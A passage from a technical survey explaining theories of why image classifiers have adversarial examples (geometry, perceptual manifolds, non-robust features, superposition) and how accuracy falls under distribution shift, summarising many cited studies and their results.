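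A network that misclassifies one noisy copy in a hundred thus has an adversarial example about 167 times closer than the noisy copies are. Reducing the error rate helps surprisingly little. To move the boundary out to a distance of 1, the network would have to misclassify only about one noisy copy in 10²³. On this view, adversarial examples are the nearest members of the same set of errors that random noise occasionally hits. Ford and colleagues found that even networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images had many errors around most test images, so a few difficult images do not account for the average error rate.

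The calculation assumes that the boundary is flat. If the errors instead formed a shell around the image at a distance of about 40, the network would misclassify about 1% of noisy copies without having any adversarial example nearby. So the link between noise and adversarial examples has to be tested for each network.

A theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) does not require the classifier to make mistakes on clean inputs. It covers any class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube of possible images. In a version corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, the probability that an image of the class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of another label is at least

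1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class distribution reaches anywhere in the cube. Suppose ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, so U = 10. With ε = 1, the formula gives 93%, even for a perfect classifier. Two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube are about 22.6 apart, so a distance of 1 is small. The theorem has no useful counterpart for L∞ perturbations in the cube, because the bound becomes empty when n is large, and L∞ is the norm that most robustness tests use.

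### Why people are not fooled

These theorems hold for any classifier, including a person sorting images by eye. If their conditions held for photographs, small perturbations would change people's judgements too. The perturbations that make networks misclassify images leave people's judgements unchanged, so some classifier of photographs avoids at least these errors, and high dimension alone cannot be their cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. People may still be less robust than they seem, because they have never faced a white-box attack, as nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system.

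Robust image classifiers may still be possible, most likely because photographs are not spread over the cube as the theorems require. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. If this is true of every class and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists. The highest density U then also grows exponentially, so the cube theorem no longer guarantees adversarial examples.

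Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether real images meet the first condition. They computed the volume of the smallest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which the class varies. For photographs of food at 64 by 64 pixels, the average class's box had a volume of about e⁻¹·⁵³ⁿ, where n is 12,288. The exponent per dimension increased with resolution in all three of their datasets. With these volumes, the cube theorem's lower bound on the probability is far below zero, so the theorem implies nothing about such images. The measurement is rough because the researchers needed more images than dimensions and had to create most of them by flipping, cropping and filtering the originals. They did not test whether the classes are far enough apart, because they considered that test intractable for real images.

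They then tested whether attacks become easier at higher resolution anyway. They trained 192 networks on the same images at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, with four architectures and four training or defence methods. They compared the most robust network at each resolution by the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool it on 90% of images. Between 64 and 400 pixels, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for classifying food photographs and by more than 20 for identifying which image generator had made a picture.

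These factors depend on how one measures the change. For the food photographs, the L2 length of the perturbation rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, because it covered 39 times as many values. The larger images were harder to attack under a fixed L2 limit, but easier relative to their own L2 length. The per-value measure is arguably closer to what a viewer notices, so the trend matters in practice. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open whether the trend comes from geometry, the distribution of images or the architecture of the networks.

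### The off-manifold conjecture

Researchers often picture natural images as a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. If this picture is right, a network receives no training on most of that space. Turning a cat's head or dimming the light moves an image along the surface, while moving off it produces an image no camera would record. According to the off-manifold conjecture, adversarial examples lie just off the surface, where the training data do not constrain the network. The hope of detecting adversarial examples by their low likelihood rests on this conjecture.

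Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but also found others on it. They used a generative model that turns a short code into an image, and searched for a small change to the code instead of to the pixels. Every image this search can produce lies on the model's approximation of the manifold, but the classifier still got some of them wrong.

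A network's robustness to these on-manifold examples was closely tied to its accuracy on new images, and training on them improved that accuracy. This makes sense because an on-manifold adversarial example is an ordinary test error found by deliberate search. By contrast, more training data improved accuracy without reducing robustness to ordinary perturbations. The off-manifold conjecture therefore describes the usual attacks well, but it cannot cover all adversarial examples. A likelihood check would have no basis for rejecting the on-manifold ones, and an attacker may be able to make the density model assign high likelihood to the rest.

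Boundary tilting is one explanation of why the usual attacks leave the data manifold. The gradient is roughly perpendicular to the decision boundary, so if the boundary is almost parallel to the data manifold, the gradient points away from the manifold. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt and so keeps adversarial examples near the manifold. In its experiments, training against stronger attacks brought adversarial examples closer to the manifold, as the conjecture predicts, but the paper did not prove that a change in tilt was responsible.

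### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues focus on the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a given class, rather than the dimension of the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for class c as the set of all images x in the cube with p(c|x) > 0.9. The perceptual manifold for "cat" therefore contains every image that the network confidently classifies as a cat, whether or not a person would agree.

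To sample this set, they started from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly adjusted it by gradient ascent on log p(c|x), projecting the result back into the cube after each step. They stopped as soon as the network's confidence passed 0.9. From up to a million such samples they computed the variance vⱼ along each principal direction, and from the variances the participation ratio:

(Σ vⱼ)² / Σ vⱼ²

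The ratio estimates how many directions account for most of the variation. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If one of the ten has nine times the variance of each of the other nine, the ratio falls to 3.6.

| Set of images | Participation ratio | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | 3,072 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network, 0% robust accuracy | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
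| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | 3,072 |
| Natural images of one ImageNet class | about 20 | 150,528 |
| Standard ImageNet network, 0% robust accuracy | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

CLIP's sets were similarly large, and the set for a string of random letters had as high a dimension as the set for a real caption. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment". They propose that this misalignment causes adversarial examples, because a "cat" set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every picture of a dog or a truck.

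A simplified model makes this precise. Let the set be an ellipsoid that extends in d of the cube's D dimensions, with its centre at a random point, and pick another random point x. The expected squared distance from x to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, the gap between x and the ellipsoid is the difference between two independent random numbers from 0 to 1. The variance of each number is 1/12, so the squared gap averages 1/6. There are D − d such directions. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 510 for d = 10 and only 2 for d = 3,060. The second term is the distance that remains within the other d directions if the ellipsoid is too small to reach x.

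In simulations with this model, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as d rose to its maximum. That is still a distance of about 7, whereas the standard limit of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.74. So the model shows that high-dimensional sets are closer together, but not that they are as close as real adversarial examples are to the original inputs.

Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets that were lower-dimensional and farther from random noise. They saw the same trends on ImageNet. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter than distances from noise, but the two were closely related. For the most robust networks, some samples from the lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable as a horse, dog or deer, while samples from nearly all other sets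 looked like noise. Dimension does not fall gradually across the whole range of robust accuracy, since a network with 43% robust accuracy still had participation ratios (a measure of dimension) between 1,397 and 3,016.

The correlation does not establish that high dimension causes fragility. Adversarial training could independently make networks more robust and shrink the sets, and none of the 18 networks had been trained to lower the dimension. The comparison with people is also indirect, because natural photographs are only some of the images that a person would confidently call a cat. Others include drawings and very noisy images.

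The measured dimension may also partly reflect the fragility it is meant to explain, because of how the images were sampled. If a tiny change to noise is enough to make a fragile network classify it as a cat with 90% confidence, the sampled images are still almost pure noise, which varies equally in all directions. By the same formula, a million images of unaltered noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the standard network's. A more direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional sets, without training them on adversarial examples, and then attack them.

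## Fragile but predictive features as an explanation

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that standard attacks often alter patterns that people do not see or do not use, but that distinguish cats from dogs in new photographs as well as in the training set. A perturbation that changes a network's answer from "dog" to "cat" can therefore contain information about cats. Most geometric explanations give no reason to expect this, because in them the perturbation only moves the image across a boundary that happens to be close. A network that relies on these patterns has not learned anything false. Training rewards accuracy alone, and the patterns improve accuracy.

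### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. How furry an animal looks could be a feature, and so could a faint texture spread over the whole picture. For a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define three terms:

- A useful feature agrees with the label on average, so E[y · f(x)] > 0.
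- A robust feature still agrees with the label after the worst permitted perturbation, so E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0, where the minimum runs over every permitted δ.
- A useful, non-robust feature agrees with the label on clean inputs, but an attacker can make it disagree on average.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial problem with both robust and fragile features. Each input has 10,001 entries and a label y, which is +1 or −1. One strong entry equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. The other 10,000 entries are weak, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and variance 1. A single weak entry has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean of 0.03y is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign is right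 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change every entry by up to 0.06 can shift all the weak entries towards the wrong class. This moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y and reduces the average's accuracy to 0.13%. The strong entry is always near +1 or −1, so the attack doesn't change its sign and it remains right 95% of the time. In terms of the definitions, the attack lowers the strong entry's usefulness from 0.90 to 0.84 and the rescaled average's from about 0.95 to −0.95. Ordinary training puts more weight on the average because it is more useful on clean data.

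Combining the entries differently does not avoid the problem. The strong entry is wrong in 5% of inputs, but a classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on only 1%, so it must follow the weak entries in at least four fifths of the cases where the strong entry is wrong. The attacker can make the other 95% of inputs look exactly like these cases, with the strong entry pointing to one class and the weak entries to the other. The classifier still follows the weak entries at least four fifths of the time, which now gives the wrong answer. On the remaining 5% of inputs, every entry points to the wrong class after the attack. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. More generally, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e in this problem.

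More training data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, which lies in the distribution itself. If each of the d weak entries has mean 3/√d, classifying by their average is equally accurate for any d, but the shift needed to reverse that average shrinks as d grows. The model may also explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the robust solution ignores the weak entries and is only 95% accurate. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it when they used the full datasets.

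In the model, no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate, whereas people seem to manage both with photographs. But the fragility does not depend on this trade-off. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training produces a fragile one because the trained classifier also uses the non-robust feature.

### Stripping the fragile features from a dataset

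Nobody can list the features of a photograph one by one, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to build altered versions of CIFAR-10. To keep mainly robust features, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a robust network by adversarial training with an L2 limit of 0.5, and treated the activations of its last hidden layer as the features it uses.
2. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as x. They gave the adjusted image the label of x.
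3. They trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way, with no attack during training, and tested it on the original test images.

The random starting image is unrelated to the label, so whatever remains of it gives the new network no information about the class. A control experiment repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
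|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Images built from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Images built from the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training can therefore produce a partly robust network, and the choice of data makes a large difference. The result held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the images, and under PGD attacks of up to 2,500 steps. Still, the new network is much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the shortfall comes from the mismatch between adjusted and ordinary images. When the adjusted images started from random noise instead of random photographs, the network kept 48.3% accuracy at 0.25 on the original test images and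 62.5% on test images adjusted like the training set.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

The stripped dataset shows that removing something from the images helps, but not that the removed part was useful. To test its usefulness, Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset in which only the fragile features should point to the right answer:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they chose a target label t and used PGD, with an L2 limit of 0.5, to push the network towards answering t.
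3. They stored the perturbed image with t as its label.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on clean images with their true labels.

To a person, this training set looks mislabelled. Yet when Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets at random, the new network classified 63.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine groups of animals, the figure was 87.9%.

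Choosing targets at random removes any link between an image's visible content and its label, but the attack may still push robust features slightly towards the target, and a network could learn from these traces. Gabriel Goh, then at OpenAI, showed that such leakage can account for a small amount of test accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues had already controlled for it in another version of the experiment, in which the target is always the next class in the list. Every cat is then labelled "deer", so a network that learned what cats look like would label clean cats "deer". The network trained on this version gave 43.7% of clean test images their true labels, and only 16.2% the label of the next class. When the perturbations came from a robust network instead, these figures were 5.8% and 65.5%, as expected if those perturbations contained few useful, fragile features.

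The learned patterns also worked on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected separately. The network trained on next-class labels scored 44% on it.

If different networks pick up the same fragile features, adversarial examples should transfer between them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on next-class images made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

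### Objections and replies

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper in August 2019, and the original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). In the most direct challenge, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples without useful features. His attack pushes a chosen network towards the target label while keeping ten others, trained from different starting points, on the true label. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, it fooled the chosen network on 98.6% of images but transferred to a newly trained network on only 0.8%. Ordinary PGD fooled the chosen network on 99.6% and transferred on 52.1%.

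He then repeated the next-class experiment with both attacks.

| Source of the perturbations | True label on clean images | Next-class label on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, PGD, L2 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran, PGD, L2 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, L2 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, L∞ 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

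Training on the non-transferring examples taught a network almost nothing about the true labels. Nakkiran concluded that PGD finds features, but that a network also has many adversarial examples that come only from its own flaws. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this. They said they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features, and that the lack of transfer supported their explanation of why other examples do transfer. They also argued that networks rely more on the fragile features than on the visible ones in the next-class dataset. The table supports this for L2 perturbations, but in Nakkiran's L∞ experiment the network relied on the visible content more often, even with ordinary PGD.

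Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. He generated all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise and mislabelled 10% of them. A simple classifier can withstand L∞ changes of 0.9 on this problem. When a deep network was trained until it memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its predictions on almost every test image. The same network was robust if he stopped training after one pass through the data. The cause here is overfitting, as in Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries.

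The definition of a non-robust feature is also open to criticism, because for any robust feature one can write down a fragile function that gives the same values on all real data and differs only elsewhere. Under this definition, every dataset therefore has useful non-robust features, so we learn nothing about the data from their existence. Goh made a related point by showing that the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one is both useful and fragile. Engstrom and colleagues replied that an attack on such a sum would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on the attacked images would not learn the true labels. The next-class experiment rules out such sums as an explanation of its result, but the definition still needs to be fixed.

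Eric Wallace, of the Allen Institute for AI, suggested that the new network may be copying the old one. Training a network on another's outputs, known as distillation, can work even with odd inputs. In his experiments, a new network learned to recognise digits from pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labelled as digits. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the effect appears across architectures, so the new network cannot be copying weights, and that copying useful features is what their theory describes. Nakkiran's experiment also counts against the idea that any labels from the old network are enough. The old network gave almost all of his non-transferring examples the same labels used in training, but a new network trained on them did not learn to classify clean images.

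All these tests concern networks trained to predict labels, and one of the Distill comments gives evidence that features useful for that task can hinder others. Reiichiro Nakano used robust networks for style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture by matching a network's internal activations. An ordinary ResNet does this badly, and a robust one does it much better. Engstrom and colleagues found that VGG and AlexNet, two older networks that are good at style transfer, have early layers almost as robust as the robust ResNet's. But the quality of a repainted picture is an imprecise measure, and it does not show whether a model trained without labels would learn the same fragile features.

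Some evidence suggests that people can detect traces of what the networks respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people saw adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer would give. They picked the computer's label at rates well above chance for most of the images. However, guessing a machine's answer is a different task from naming the object, so the result does not show that the perturbations changed what people saw.

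### Superposition

Another explanation concerns how a network stores its features. A layer with d units outputs d numbers, which form a vector h. Many researchers who study the inner workings of networks assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space, so that

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is how strongly the input activates it. Only d directions can all be at right angles to each other. A network can store more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The cost appears when a later layer reads off feature j:

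vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because an ordinary input activates few features at once, and the network can learn an offset that cancels weak readings. Suppose a feature overlaps with 200 others by 0.1 or −0.1 each. An ordinary image that activates five of them at strength 1 changes the reading by at most 0.5. An attacker who changes all 200 by 0.05, matching the sign of each change to the sign of its overlap, shifts the reading by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, as much as the feature itself would at full strength. This is the earlier argument about many small contributions, applied to stored features instead of pixels.

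*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small artificial networks became more vulnerable as they stored more features per dimension, but left open how much this matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When most features are zero in most inputs, features rarely interfere with each other, so the networks store more of them. Gorton and Lewis varied how often features were active across 30 networks, and attacked each network with a perturbation whose length was 10% of the input's. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except in a range where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions along the same line.

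They also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared, features overlapped about half as much on average as they did under ordinary training. But many robust networks were more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions must matter as well as their number.

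*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial classification task. Each input contains numbers that count as evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Attacks succeeded when the network had fewer hidden dimensions than classes.

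They derived the most effective perturbation from the overlaps between class directions, and PGD found nearly the same one. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. This agreement is not very surprising, because the network is linear and the derived perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two class scores.

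In their transfer experiment, when the inputs for different classes varied independently, each training run arranged the class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When related classes tended to be active together, all runs arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, a small ImageNet classifier. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features in a large learned list. The autoencoders reconstructed the adversarially trained networks' activations more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial images made with PGD also activated 2.8 times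 as many features in the last group of layers as clean images did (about 351 versus 126), which is what one would expect if attacks nudge many features at once.

Both measurements are indirect. A robust network that has discarded fragile patterns has fewer features to store, so the theory of non-robust features also predicts better reconstruction. Adversarial training could also produce both effects separately, as with the link between dimension and robustness that Salvatore and colleagues found.

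Stevinson and colleagues varied the amount of superposition by inserting a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformer classifiers. They then measured how an attack that changes the predicted class from one to another affects the scores of the remaining classes. In one case, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional layer, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation was 0.16. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

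The value for two dimensions is high partly because a two-dimensional vector has few ways to move from one class to another. Stevinson and colleagues also trained networks without the narrow layer. A strong penalty on large weights reduced the activations to about six effective dimensions and raised the correlation to 0.79. A weak penalty left about 29 effective dimensions and a correlation of 0.14, yet attacks still succeeded. Overlap between the ten class directions therefore cannot be the main reason why an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is fragile. Overlap between features in earlier layers might be, but the researchers had only preliminary results for those layers. They claim that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

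### Where the two explanations differ

If predictive but fragile patterns cause adversarial examples, widening a network should not make it robust. The classifier that averages 10,000 weak entries is a single weighted sum with no hidden layer, so it has no superposition, yet it fails completely on adversarial examples. If superposition is the cause, widening a network while keeping the same data should make it more robust, and the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions overlap. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, robust accuracy did fall steadily as more classes shared a fixed number of dimensions.

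The next-class experiment favours the theory of non-robust features, which directly predicts the surprising result. Gorton and Lewis explain the result by supposing that attacks activate interfering combinations of useful features. But this interference depends on how a particular network's directions are arranged, so a new network could learn from it only if its directions were arranged similarly. Stevinson and colleagues found similar arrangements of the class directions in image classifiers trained from different starting points. However, the next-class result also holds across different architectures, which they did not compare.

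An attack from "truck" to "car" also disturbs the score for "horse". Superposition explains this side effect, but a pattern's usefulness for telling trucks from cars does not. The two causes can operate together, since a network may store fragile but predictive patterns in overlapping directions. To separate their contributions, researchers would have to change superposition throughout a real image classifier without changing what it learns from the data, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing so.

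## Why accuracy falls on data unlike the training set

Accuracy can also fall without an attacker, when new data differ from the training data in place, time or source (a distribution shift). Even a slight shift can lower a good network's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

### How much accuracy falls

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could to avoid any distribution shift. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals and had crowd workers check them under nearly the same instructions. Every model did worse on the new images. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best ImageNet model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

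The newest models tended to lose the least accuracy. If years of tuning against the same test images had inflated the original scores, they should have lost the most. The new images were probably a little harder. Crowd workers had picked out the photographs that showed a named class, and Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test set according to how many workers had picked each one. Accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set for the version whose images were picked by 93% of workers on average, and 11.8 points lower for the version averaging 73%. The researchers had removed wrongly labelled images from all three versions, so a detail of data cleaning was enough to change accuracy by about 14 points. A small experiment on CIFAR-10 suggested that people did not find the new images harder.

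A change of location has a larger effect. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's warmth or movement, at ten locations in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures taken at the same locations on other days and at nine new locations in the same region. The error rate was 19.1% at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.1% and 19.6%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones, so distracting scenery outside the crop cannot be the whole problem.

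Researchers can also create distribution shifts with software. To build the benchmark ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered ImageNet's test images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. For each type of corruption, they added up a network's error rates over the five levels and divided by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images it made 55% as many (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%), so its improvement over AlexNet carried over only partly to corrupted images.

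*WILDS* (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. On one of them, the Camelyon17 set of medical tissue slides, it reports 93.2% accuracy on new slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from an unfamiliar hospital. This 22.9-point gap is wider than the 17-point gap in the later comparison by Li and colleagues.

A gap like this can mislead if the new data are simply harder. *WILDS* gives the example of finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields, which is more difficult where farmers plant more densely. Where the data allowed, *WILDS* therefore trained a second network on a mixture that included some data from the new conditions, and tested both networks on the same images. For wheat, the network trained on the mixture scored 63.3% and the ordinary one 49.6%, so the shift lowered the score by about 14 points. The two Camelyon17 figures above come from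 different slides, but some networks in a later study scored about 95% at both the familiar hospitals and the new one, so the new hospital's slides cannot be much harder.

### When only the proportions change

In a subpopulation shift, every kind of input in the test data also occurs in the training data, but in different proportions. Researchers often measure its effect by worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any subgroup.

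Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created Waterbirds, a standard example. They placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds, usually waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on these images had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird type and background. The average can stay high despite such failures because the rare combinations have little effect on it. A network that misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land would lose only 1.2 points of training accuracy.

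Average accuracy also depends on the weight given to each group. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) notes that the Waterbirds test set has a different balance of groups from the training set, so the fraction of test images classified correctly is not the in-distribution accuracy.

### Effective robustness and the trend line

A network can do well on shifted data simply because it is a better classifier overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* with two hypothetical networks. Network A scores 80% on the usual test set and 75% on shifted data, while network B scores 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for A.

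To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues plotted the two accuracies of many ordinary networks against each other and fitted a trend line. If β(a) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a network with ID accuracy a, the effective robustness of a network f is

ρ(f) = accuracy of f on OOD data − β(accuracy of f on ID data)

For the re-collected ImageNet test set, Recht and colleagues' line is β(a) = 1.11a − 20.2, in percent. A network that scores 80% on the original images should score 68.6% on the new ones. If it scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points. A training method can raise effective robustness just by making a network worse on the original images, so Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, the change the method makes to OOD accuracy.

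The trend lines fit surprisingly well. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours. After they rescaled the accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, a single line accounted for 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models on one re-collected CIFAR-10 test set. For satellite photographs from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Training a network for longer, using more data of the same kind or changing its size moved it along the line but not off it.

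Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Suppose also that a network with skill s classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Averaging over the images gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

After rescaling with Φ⁻¹, accuracy is a linear function of skill s on every test set, so the networks' rescaled accuracies on any two test sets lie on a line. With σ² = 1, raising the mean difficulty by 0.5 lowers a network with 90% accuracy to 82% and one with 60% to 46%, so the weaker network loses more. Recht and colleagues did not claim that this model is the true explanation. It gives each network a single skill, so it cannot represent a network that copes unusually well with a particular shift.

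Camelyon17 doesn't follow the pattern. Among Miller and colleagues' networks with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation, and strong data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered copies of the images, only reduced it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong labels combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy negative, so that the models with the highest ID accuracy do worst on OOD data.

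### Shortcuts and underspecification

Networks with the same test accuracy can behave differently on other data because more than one rule fits the training data. Researchers call this underspecification. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives an example in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. A network could classify these pictures by shape, location, or number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. In-distribution test images have the same regularities, so accuracy on them cannot show which rule a network has learned. A small fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared elsewhere.

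Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on in-distribution test data but fails on out-of-distribution data where the intended rule would still work. They accept that this definition depends on someone's intention, because nothing in the training images favours shape over location. Architecture also matters, since a convolutional network's shared weights would have ruled out the location shortcut.

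Networks can learn similar shortcuts from real datasets. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays well at several hospitals but poorly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Some hospitals had many more pneumonia cases than others, so knowing the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. Beery and colleagues tested a commercial image-recognition service on pictures of cows. It recognised a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a picture of a cow on a beach did not include "cow".

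A shortcut can also be part of the object itself. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by surface texture. In photographs, both cues normally indicate the same label, so the study used style transfer to make pictures in which they conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly go by shape in such tests. For the cat picture, a standard ResNet-50 assigned probabilities of 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan", leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat.

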